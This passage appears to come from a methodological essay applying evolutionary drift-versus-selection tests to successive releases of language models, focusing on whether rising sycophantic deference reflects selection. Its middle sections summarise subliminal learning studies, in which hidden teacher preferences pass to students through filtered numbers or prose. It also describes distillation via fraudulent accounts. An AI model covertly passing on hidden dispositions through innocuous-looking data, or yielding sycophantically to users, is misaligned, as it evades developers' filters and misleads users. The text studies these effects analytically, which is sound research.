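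Søren Riis proves a similar result for a shared body of text in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. If each generation replaces a share α of the text with M newly generated words, the frequency μ of a word changes with variance α²μ(1 − μ)/M. Replacing a tenth of the text therefore makes the typical step a tenth as large as replacing all of it. The new batch lacks the word with probability (1 − μ)^M, so rare words disappear first. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 words, and if the batch replaces the whole text, the word is lost permanently.

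Riis also ran this process on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. Plain recycling made the text more generic. Adding a form of selection, which filtered out continuations that would soon reach a dead end, made it more repetitive. Since both drift and selection reduced variety, a tester can't tell from a loss of variety which one occurred. Riis does not claim that transformers follow these equations. The proof shows what pure copying would do, and actual models could behave differently.

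Gilestro measured how far real networks depart from pure copying. Two networks that generate sequences, one recurrent and one feedforward, gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, overproduced its most common outputs and lost variety faster. After fifteen generations of training on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it had gone from thirty kinds of digit to one. Gilestro reproduced the slower loss by adding a small rate of mutation towards other items to the copying step, and the faster loss by adding a tendency to exaggerate whatever is already common.

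These biases mean that a score can move steadily without selection. Suppose each generation slightly exaggerates its parent's preferences, multiplying the log-odds of every choice by 1.1. If a model backs down 10% of the time, its child would back down about 8% of the time and its fourth-generation descendant about 4%, even with unlimited training data. A tester who assumes that the average change is zero would mistake this directed change for selection. The weak trend towards more conventional answers in Parikh's census might have a similar cause. Testers should therefore measure the average shift from parent to child as well as the spread among children.

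Adding real data limits drift. Gilestro finds that the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training set. When real examples are a small minority, m of them per generation preserve 2m/(2m + 1) of the variety in their source, which is two-thirds for one example and 95% for ten. If people back down in 10% of the real examples, a lineage's score would vary around 10% with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points with ten examples per generation, or about 2 points with a hundred. A company that keeps reusing the same human-written conversations might see very little drift, even over many generations.

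### Comparing change with the variance per generation

Traits such as tooth size depend on many genes, so it is easier to follow the population's average than the frequency of each gene. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, worked out how far that average should drift. The parents of each generation are a random sample, which shifts the average by a random amount with variance h²σ²/N. Here σ² is the variance among individuals, h² is the heritable share of it, and N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an ideal population that would drift equally fast. The variances of independent steps add, so the variance after t generations is

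t·h²σ²/N.

A change much larger than the square root of this is evidence against drift.

Lande applied the test to fossils and found that drift could often have produced the observed changes, even in very large populations. For example, drift could explain 42 million years of change in the teeth of early horses if about half the variation was heritable and the effective population was below roughly 60,000 (Walsh 2015, *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits*).

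Over longer periods the original variation runs out, and further drift depends on new mutations. Population size then cancels out, as in Kimura's calculation, and the variance between separate lineages grows by 2σ²_m per generation, where σ²_m is the variance that new mutations add. Michael Lynch used this result in 1990 to test whether mammal skulls had changed faster or slower than they would have by drift alone. *Testing Evolutionary and Dispersion Scenarios for the Settlement of the New World* (2010) describes Lynch's measure, which divides the variance between groups by the variance within them and adjusts for the number of generations since their common ancestor.

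The two versions of the test can give different results for the same fossils. Walsh describes a foraminifer, a single-celled sea creature with a shell, whose size changed by 1.49 standard deviations in about 500,000 generations. Under Lande's version, with a heritability of 0.3, drift could explain the change only if the effective population was below about 260,000. Fossil evidence suggests it was more than a million, so this version rejects drift. Under the version based on mutation, drift is fast enough if mutations add at least 0.00000044 of the trait's environmental variance per generation. Typical measurements are thousands of times higher, so this version does not reject drift. Walsh slightly prefers Lande's version, because many mutations measured in laboratories would be too harmful to spread in a large population.

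Palaeontologists have to assume these quantities, but a developer can measure the equivalent for a model by training several seed replicates from one parent and calculating the variance in their scores, s². Biologists did something similar with maize in a 1963 experiment. Each plant fertilised itself and produced two new lines in every generation, and the researchers estimated the input of new mutations from the rise in genetic variance over five generations.

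A model lineage is simpler than an animal population in one respect, because one candidate becomes the parent of the entire next generation and passes on its whole random deviation. If children keep what they inherit and the company chooses candidates without regard to the trait, the trait's standard deviation after t generations is s√t, where s is the standard deviation of the random change in one generation.

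### Testing the rise in deference

Suppose the company releases a fifth version that also backs down 25% of the time, so deference has risen by 15 points in four generations. The scores of seed replicates of a typical version have a standard deviation of 3 points. Four generations of drift would then give a standard deviation of 3 × √4 = 6 points, and 15 points is 2.5 times that. Drift would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, only about 1.2% of the time.

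This is fairly good evidence if the outsider chose deference in advance. But among twenty independent traits, the chance that at least one would drift that far is about 22%. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, a trait would have to move by about 3 standard deviations, or 18 points, so the observed 15 points would not be significant.

The 3-point standard deviation is an estimate. With ten replicates, the 95% range for the true variance runs from 0.47 to 3.33 times the measured one, according to Walsh, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5 points. The rise in deference could therefore be as little as 1.4 standard deviations or as much as 3.6. Three replicates would give almost no information, since the true standard deviation could then be anywhere from 1.6 to 19 points.

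Part of the measured spread may also come from noise in the test. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that asking each question only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and that results are most stable when the randomness is turned off. This noise does not accumulate over generations. If repeated tests of a single replicate have a standard deviation of 2 points, the real spread among replicates is √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 points. Drift over four generations, plus noise in the first and last measurements, would then give a standard deviation of 5.3 points instead of 6.

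The calculation also assumes that each child fully inherits its parent's deviation. Walsh describes a mutation model with partial inheritance, in which a new gene variant keeps a fraction τ of the old variant's effect and adds a random amount. For deference, τ would be the fraction of a parent's deviation from the recipe's usual score that its child keeps. The experiment proposed in the first section, which puts a more deferential and a less deferential candidate through the next round of training, would measure τ.

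| Share inherited (τ) | Standard deviation of the difference between versions one and five | Size of a 15-point rise | Chance that any of 20 traits moves that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 2.5 standard deviations | 22% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 3.2 standard deviations | 3% |
| 0 | 4.2 points | 3.5 standard deviations | 1% |

When τ is zero, each version is an independent draw from the same training recipe, so versions a hundred generations apart should differ no more than consecutive versions do. The same rise is then much harder to explain by chance. Fine-tuning probably keeps τ fairly high for traits that the new examples don't affect, while retraining from scratch should bring it close to zero.

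### What seed replicates leave out

Researchers seldom train many replicates because each one costs as much as the original. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes the largest set among the studies discussed here. Its 45 additional pretraining runs bring the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

A small average difference between models can hide larger differences in particular cases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of these seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, all the models learned roughly how common each word is, so they became very similar. They then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models slowly became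 more alike again, but the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started. On rare words, the trained models disagreed more than untrained ones. If the same is true of behaviour, a disposition that appears only in unusual situations will drift more than one that appears in every conversation, and a tester needs to measure s separately for each.

Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about dispositions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Five random draws typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, so this range suggests a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. If deference varied that much, the 15-point rise would be under 2 standard deviations and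 would not be significant even if deference were the only trait tested. In the same study, fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than its base model, whatever the seed, so the directed change was much clearer than the random variation.

A seed mainly determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured how much this randomness affects cognitive biases by fine-tuning with three seeds and holding everything else constant. This design isolates the effect of the seed, but it leaves out other kinds of chance that affect real lineages.

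The most obvious problem is that the seed replicates all use the same data. In Gilestro's learner, drift comes entirely from which of the parent's answers happen to be in the training sample. Replicates trained on one fixed sample would all have the same answers, so their spread would show none of this drift. A developer could fix this by drawing a new sample of the parent's answers for each replicate, or by asking new raters to score the same answers.

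Companies also change their recipes between releases, and a change made for reasons unrelated to deference, such as adding programming data, could shift deference a little. If these side effects have no consistent direction, they behave like drift. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 4 points per generation for new data samples and 5 for unrelated recipe changes.

| Sources of chance | Standard deviation per generation | After four generations | Size of a 15-point rise |
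|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Seeds and data samples | 5.0 points | 10.0 points | 1.5 standard deviations |
| Seeds, data samples and recipes | 7.1 points | 14.1 points | 1.1 standard deviations |

With all three sources included, a rise of 15 points would be ordinary. But almost anything can count as an unrelated change, including one that raised deference on purpose. A company could guard against this by listing its recipe changes and the reasons for them before anyone tests for deference. An outsider can't do that, but could check how far twenty or thirty other dispositions moved over the same releases. If most of them moved two or three times as far as the seed replicates predict, then s is too small for all of them, and deference would have to move clearly further than the others to suggest selection.

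### Change slower than drift

A trait can also change less than drift alone would predict. This usually suggests stabilising selection, which keeps a trait near some best value by removing extremes in both directions. When Lynch applied the rate test to placental mammals, most skulls had changed ten to a hundred times more slowly than the lowest estimated rate of neutral drift. The exception was the differences among modern human populations, which were slightly above that minimum. Mammal skulls look very diverse, so without a model of drift it would be easy to conclude that selection had driven them apart.

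However, slow change in a trait does not show that selection acts on that trait. Fruit flies have plenty of genetic variation in wing shape, but *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (2026) notes that wing shape evolves orders of magnitude more slowly than this variation would predict. In its simulations, strong stabilising selection on wing size alone slowed the evolution of every shape trait by about a factor of a hundred, because many of the same mutations affect both size and shape. *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* (2026) calls this indirect effect "apparent" stabilising selection and tests the idea with measurements of 91,632 offspring from 2,110 parents. Similarly, a company that checks candidate models only for instruction-following could hold deference steady if candidates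 whose deference had shifted also tended to follow instructions badly.

In model lineages, another possible explanation is that each round of training resets the trait. If τ is near zero, deference will stay close to the recipe's usual score even if no candidate is ever rejected. To show that selection is responsible, a tester would need to find that the candidates' scores vary more than those of the models the company chose.

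Comparing only the first and last versions is nearly useless for detecting stability. If drift in a lineage has a standard deviation of 6 points, the total change would have to be under 0.2 points to count as too small for chance drift at the 2.5% level, and few tests are that precise. The individual steps are more informative. If s is 3 points, four steps would count as too small if their typical size was below about 1 point. With twenty steps, that threshold rises to about 2 points.

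### The frequency increment test

All these calculations need an estimate of s, which outsiders usually don't have. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, developed a test that estimates the strength of drift from the series itself. If v_i is a gene variant's frequency at time t_i, the test rescales each change as

Y_i = (v_i − v_{i−1}) / √(2v_{i−1}(1 − v_{i−1})(t_i − t_{i−1})).

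Drift moves a frequency further when it is near 50% and when more time passes, and the denominator adjusts for both. Under drift, the rescaled changes should follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends on population size. An ordinary t-test then checks whether their mean is too far from zero, given how much they vary. The test needs at least three time points, because two give only one change, which isn't enough to estimate variability.

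For the first four versions of the deferential family, the rescaled changes are 0.094, 0.102 and 0.108. Because they are all positive and nearly equal, the test gives a probability of about 0.002 and rejects drift. Including version five, which shows no change from version four, raises the probability to about 0.06, and the test no longer rejects drift at the usual 5% level. The first result was so strong only because the three steps were so similar that the test in effect estimated a typical random step of 0.3 to 0.4 points, roughly a tenth of what the seed replicates showed. It is safer to use replicates when they are available.

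Even in larger data sets, selection that is too weak cannot be distinguished from noise, and very strong selection can finish between two measurements, so that later measurements add nothing. For example, if deference jumps from 10% to 25% in one release and then stays there, the test will probably miss it. Small samples also reduce the test's power. Feder and colleagues applied it to viruses that had evolved at high temperatures, with ten or fewer viruses sampled at each time. Only one mutation gave a significant result, although most of the mutations were probably beneficial.

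Linguists have applied the test to language change, which is quite similar to change in model lineages because speakers learn from other people's output. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, examined 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in two centuries of American texts. The test rejected drift for only six verbs, and about two rejections would be expected by chance. Four of the six were becoming irregular ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck"), although many linguists had expected selection for regular forms. Among twenty verbs with no clear sign of selection, rarer ones tended to fluctuate more, as the Wright–Fisher model predicts if each use of a word counts as a member of the population.

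The same team found that drift could explain the rise of "do" in questions ("Did you ask?") but not in negative statements ("You did not ask"). They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that selection then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. If this is right, a change can begin as drift and continue as selection, so a single verdict for a whole series may mislead.

Verbs do not have generations, so researchers have to group the texts into periods. *Drift, finite populations, and language change* (Clark, 2020) shows that this grouping can make drift look like selection. Clark simulated a population of 50 in which each step copied one random individual and deleted another. The trait's frequency fluctuated irregularly for 1,000 steps, but when he averaged it over five periods, it dipped and then rose in a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists have often taken as a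 sign of selection.

Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the verb analysis with 13 ways of grouping the dates. With most groupings, the test still identified between three and seven verbs as under selection, so the general conclusion held, but which verbs it identified depended on the grouping. "Sneak" was significant in almost all groupings with periods of varying length and in none with periods of fixed length, while "awake" was significant in only one grouping. Between 9 and 11 verbs never showed signs of selection, and none showed them in every grouping. In simulations of pure drift, the test gave the expected 5% of false positives for ungrouped data but more after grouping.

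Karjus and colleagues also point out that if speakers first favour a new form and later go back to the old one, testing the whole series will indicate drift, although testing either half alone would indicate selection.

Grouping models by date matters less for one company's releases, which are already separate generations, but it matters a great deal for open models. A tester tracking the share of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face that back down under pressure would have to decide whether to count by week, month or quarter. The safest approach is to choose in advance and then check whether other choices give the same result. The overall share of dispositions under selection may well be reliable even when the verdict on deference is not.

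### Why a few releases reveal so little

The effect of steady selection grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the typical size of drift grows with the square root of that number. Suppose selection adds 3 points of deference per generation to a lineage that also drifts randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 points per generation. After four generations the expected rise is 12 points, or 2 standard deviations, and a test of deference alone would detect it about half the time. A test that corrects for checking twenty traits would detect it about 15% of the time. After sixteen generations the expected rise is 4 standard deviations, and the stricter test would detect it about 84% of the time. But by then the company's recipe and its users' tastes would probably have changed, so selection would no longer be steady.

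Fossil series are usually longer than this. Walsh cites a review of 709 series that had between 7 and 114 samples each, with a median of 14. Even with fossil series, tests of drift often have little power. The palaeontologist Gene Hunt complained of a "tyranny of the null hypothesis", in which researchers accept drift whenever the data are too poor to reject it. Hunt fitted three models to each series, a random walk, a steady trend and stasis (fluctuation around a fixed value), and compared how well the data supported each. Among 251 series, a random walk had the most support in 123, stasis in 115 and a steady trend in only 13.

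The same comparison would suit model lineages because it doesn't treat drift as the default explanation. With four or five releases, the three models would often fit about equally well, and researchers would need to report that. Measuring the unreleased updates between versions would lengthen the series, and testing several independent lineages would add more data.

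## Does the same disposition in separate lineages show selection?

One company's four or five releases provide very little data, so a tester may want to look at several companies at once. Suppose six companies each release a series of chat models, and in every series the newest model backs down more often than the oldest. (Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend among real models.) When lineages acquire the same trait without inheriting it from a common ancestor, biologists call it convergence and often cite it as evidence of selection. *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2017) describes several groups of milkweed-eating insects that separately acquired the same changes in the protein that the plant's poison attacks.

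For the six companies, the argument would have three premises:

1. The lineages are independent, so nothing that happens in one affects the others.
2. Without a common pressure, each lineage would be as likely to become less deferential as more.
3. All six became more deferential.

The conclusion is that a common pressure acted on all of them, perhaps because users everywhere prefer models that agree with them.

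A sign test measures how surprising the agreement is. If the first two premises hold, the probability that all six lineages move in the same direction, whether up or down, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. But if shared ancestry leaves only three of them independent, the probability is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, which is very weak evidence. With five independent lineages it is about 0.06, which already misses the usual 5% threshold. As with the earlier tests, the tester must also have chosen deference in advance.

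### Lineages that share a base model

Many developers start from the same open models. Suppose six companies build on the same model, which is two generations removed from an earlier ancestor, and each company adds two generations of its own. A tester who compares the six newest models with that ancestor counts the first two generations six times.

If every generation drifts by a similar amount, half the variance in each lineage's total change is shared. All six lineages then rise only if the shared change, with its sign reversed, is smaller than each of the six separate changes. These seven random numbers come from the same distribution, so this happens one time in seven. Including the case where all six fall, the probability of agreement is 2/7, or about 29%. For n lineages it is 2/(n + 1), so twenty lineages would still agree about 10% of the time, and only with forty would the probability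 fall below 5%. It is much better to measure each lineage's change from the point where it split from the others.

However, a base model can continue to influence its descendants after they separate. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning an existing language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", relatively high.

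The ten models could have differed for other reasons, so the researchers trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a second data set, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already had these leanings before preference training.

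These reward models were small, and the experiment covered only one-word answers and two kinds of value. But the difference between the base models seems robust, since Llama favoured "freedom" over "love" relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings of their chat models, including the largest at 70 billion parameters.

This creates a less obvious form of dependence. Six companies might pretrain their own chat models and collect their own ratings, but build their reward models on Llama. Llama's leanings could then move all their chat models in the same direction. Christian and colleagues did not train chat models with their reward models, so they did not measure how much of a leaning passes from a reward model to a chat model. Still, a tester would need to know the ancestry of both the reward models and the chat models.

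### Shared text and distillation

The same experiment shows how shared data can cause convergence. During training, the Gemma-based reward model raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words such as "families". The two became more alike without anyone picking among competing variants, because they learned from the same preferences.

Web text is a much larger shared source. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* describes a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77. The models erred on much the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing.

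We can put a rough figure on how much such a correlation matters. If the changes in n lineages have an average correlation of r, they carry as much information about the average change as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent lineages. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce six lineages to three, and one of 0.77 would reduce them to about 1.2. Changes between releases may well be less correlated than errors at one moment, so the second figure is probably too pessimistic for dispositions.

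Researchers sometimes treat models from different companies as independent evidence. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers from four model families and found that their biases were strongly correlated (0.85 to 0.98). It reasonably concludes that the bias does not come from one model's training pipeline. But it also calls the four families independent, even though overlapping training text could easily have given them all the same bias.

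Distillation connects lineages more directly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. If all three companies' models picked up a habit from Claude this way, a sign test would count four lineages even though the habit came from one source.

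These links are also hard to find afterwards. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method identifies the true teacher with near-perfect accuracy when a model has a single teacher at the last stage of training. Real models are more ambiguous because the candidate teachers may have learned from each other.

*TokenPrint* (2026) compared the most likely first word of thirteen models' answers with that of DeepSeek-V3. Two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained by distillation matched DeepSeek-V3 85% of the time, but two ordinary Qwen3 models matched it 86% of the time. As a group, the distilled students did not agree with it significantly more often than other models by Chinese developers did (p = 0.13). A difference is easier to see when the base model is the same. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B agreed 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the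 ordinary version. With only thirteen models, the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a company can't always keep its lineage independent by removing any sign of a rival's dispositions from its training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student had the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction, but it often came to prefer owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect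 in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model.

The strength of the effect depends on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. After training with a very small adapter, which restricts how the weights can change, it did so 87% of the time. More data also strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a small adapter. This complicates comparisons of open models, because adapters and large synthetic data sets are both standard.

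Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that shared starting weights are necessary, because otherwise the student lacks the internal structures that connect the teacher's numbers to its preferences. Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained thousands of small students on numbers from biased teachers and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased teachers. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and their typical gain.

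| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

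Preferences can therefore pass between unrelated models through numbers alone, but the effect is usually slight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce the shift. Part of that direction is specific to one model, so a student is less likely to learn that part from an unrelated model's data.

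Transfer was more general when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, some of which involved models with billions of parameters. A company could distil its own models or open ones this way, but not a model behind a service that returns only text. The probabilities also covered animal names, which gave the students a more obvious clue, and removing those names sharply reduced the effect.

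Ordinary prose may be a more important route for passing dispositions between different companies' models. Feng and colleagues had teacher models with a hidden preference answer everyday questions. The preference passed to student models from other families even after filters had removed the answers that mentioned it. Later readers could often identify the preference from subtle traces in the text. Deference probably leaves many such traces, because a model can sound agreeable on any subject.

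Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and Tang and colleagues used mainly very small models, so deference may not pass on at the same rates. They also found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how the teachers' training documents expressed those preferences, so testing a teacher for deference would not show how much a student was likely to inherit. A clean data set is therefore weak evidence of independence in the convergence argument, especially when two lineages share a base.

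### Would chance scatter the lineages?

Lineages with no contact may still be more likely to move one way than the other. If training raises deference in 70% of lineages without any choice among candidates, six such lineages will all become more deferential about 12% of the time, and this rises to 53% if training raises deference in 90% of lineages.

Stoltzfus and McCandlish looked for this kind of bias in genetics. Swaps between T and C, or between A and G, are called transitions, and all other swaps are transversions. Each position in DNA allows one transition and two transversions, so transitions should be about half as common as transversions if mutation rates don't matter. They collected amino-acid changes that had each arisen at least twice, with good evidence that they were adaptive. In laboratory experiments, 63 changes had arisen 389 times in total, through 304 transitions and 85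 transversions. This ratio of 3.6 is about seven times the expected 0.5. In nature, 55 changes had arisen 231 times in total, with a ratio of 1.3.

The likely explanation is that transitions occur more often, and when beneficial mutations are rare, the first to become common tends to take over the population. Experiments had found little difference in fitness between transitions and transversions, although they could have missed a difference confined to the rare beneficial mutations. Changes wrongly identified as adaptive would not easily explain the laboratory result either, because they would have to make up more than half of the 63.

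Because selection acted in all of these cases, the study shows that biased variation helps determine which changes recur, but not that changes recur without selection. Other work shows that they clearly do. *Extensive parallelism in protein evolution* examined separate lineages of mammals, fruit flies and yeasts. When an amino-acid change had occurred in one lineage, it occurred in the other with 50–80% of the probability expected if neither change affected survival. Identical changes were still several times more common than the average rate of protein evolution would suggest. A long list of parallel changes is therefore poor evidence for selection unless there are more of them than neutral change would produce.

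Language models seem to have a similar bias, as one would guess from Parikh's census, where models from many developers named the same tree for no evident benefit. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) investigated where such agreement comes from. They first gave 100 open-ended requests to OLMo and Tülu models saved after each stage of fine-tuning. Each model's answers to a request were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so, much as Parikh found.

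To see whether the examples caused this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, but the model still came to use one image more than any other for most of these topics. The researchers then added one new metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the model's most common image, such as time as a river, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers, compared with only 1% to 12% for an image that had ranked sixth. The model did not adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

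Pretrained models could also produce the favourites without fine-tuning. When a prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", models from three developers completed metaphors as follows:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
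| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

This adds to Parikh's evidence that some agreement between lineages begins in pretraining. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which seems too strong. In their follow-up, the model learned an implausible image for time after five to seven copies of the metaphor. Commercial fine-tuning uses far more than 1,000 examples, and a company that wants a particular habit will include more than one example of it. The study also covers only five topics, and the favourite image sometimes changed between the pretrained model and the finished one.

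Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which supplied the 100 requests, reported that models from different families often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long identical phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still passed the original threshold for convergence. Actual pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. The same problem affects Fortier and colleagues' similarity scores, but not their counts of rivers and thieves.

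Neutral changes can serve as a baseline here too. *Estimates of molecular convergence reveal multiple genes with adaptive variation* uses a version of dN/dS to measure convergence in fish, dividing the rate at which separate lineages acquire the same nonsynonymous change by the rate at which they acquire the same synonymous one. A tester could similarly compare how often two model lineages switch to the same new answer on disposition probes and on neutral ones.

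The neutral probes would need to have the same number of possible answers as the deference probes. Suppose two lineages start with the same answers, and each changes 20% of its answers to deference probes. By chance, both will change on 4% of the probes, and they will always switch to the same new answer because a model can only back down or stand firm. Suppose each lineage also changes 30% of its answers to neutral probes, choosing among five alternatives with equal probability. Both will change on 9% of these probes but switch to the same answer on only 1.8%. Matching changes would then be 2.2 times as common on deference probes as on neutral ones, even without selection. Neutral probes with two possible answers, such as heads or tails, would avoid this.

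### Repeated inventions in AI architecture

Theodor Spiro's *Universal statistical signatures* makes the broadest claim about convergence in AI. It compiles 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications, and its main analysis covers the 568 that removed a whole component from a model's design. Of these, 68% made performance worse, 19% made little or no difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms used for comparison, only 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers testing changes they expect to help.

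There is some reason to doubt the 13%. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected experiments improved performance. Spiro attributes this to their all being removals, whereas the language model also found substitutions, but the 13% figure covers only removals. If the 140 are among the 568, about 17% of the removals extracted by the language model were beneficial, compared with none of the hand-collected ones. Extraction errors could account for part of that gap. For example, a harmful removal would look beneficial if the model mistook a rise in error rate for a rise in accuracy.

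The comparison with biology also has weaknesses. For most organisms, Spiro had only summary statistics and generated artificial samples from them, so the distributions' close match in shape is partly with reconstructed data. Published experiments tend to concern successful designs, which probably makes removals look more harmful than they would be in a typical model.

Spiro then lists fourteen design features that different research groups invented three to five times. Attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of different parts of its input, has five origins, as do normalisation, gating, positional encoding and contrastive learning. When Spiro counted only inventions from groups that worked on different applications and shared no authors, attention, normalisation and gating still had four origins each.

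These criteria do not establish independence. A researcher working on images can read a paper on translation, and Spiro acknowledges that shared conferences and preprints may have spread the ideas, so the counts are upper bounds on independent inventions. The list also includes only features with at least three inventions. Without knowing how many features appeared once or twice, we cannot tell whether repeated invention is unusually common. Spiro estimates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology, but that figure depends on comparing about twenty research groups with millions of species, and it means little if the groups were learning from one another.

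Selection on performance plausibly explains why attention and normalisation spread after they were invented, since engineers measure performance constantly. That explanation does not apply to a disposition that nobody measured.

### Correcting for shared descent

Biologists face the same problem of independence when they compare related species, and they most often address it with Joseph Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts. *Evolutionary Changes in the Complexity of the Tectum of Nontetrapods* gives the basic calculation, which divides the difference in a trait between two sister species by the square root of the total branch length since they split. Suppose two models have a common parent. One is two generations from it and backs down 24% of the time, while the other is one generation from it and backs down 18% of the time. The contrast is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. If drift has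 a standard deviation of 3 points per generation, a contrast of this size is ordinary under drift.

Contrasts are most useful for testing whether a trait correlates with a possible cause. Suppose three models built on base A learned from users' ratings and each back down 25% of the time, while three built on base B didn't learn from ratings and each back down 10% of the time. Six models on a family tree yield five contrasts, and four of these compare models on the same base, which do not differ. So although the link between ratings and deference holds across all six models, only the contrast between the two bases supports it, and the bases could differ for any number of reasons.

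*Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* lists three major assumptions of the method: the tree has the right shape, its branch lengths are correct, and traits evolve as a random walk. A deference score that each round of training resets to the recipe's usual level would violate the third assumption.

Testers could instead pick one model from each family, as linguists often do with languages. Macklin-Cordes (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, objects that this discards most of the data and still doesn't make the sample independent. In AI, models picked from different companies would still have trained on some of the same web text.

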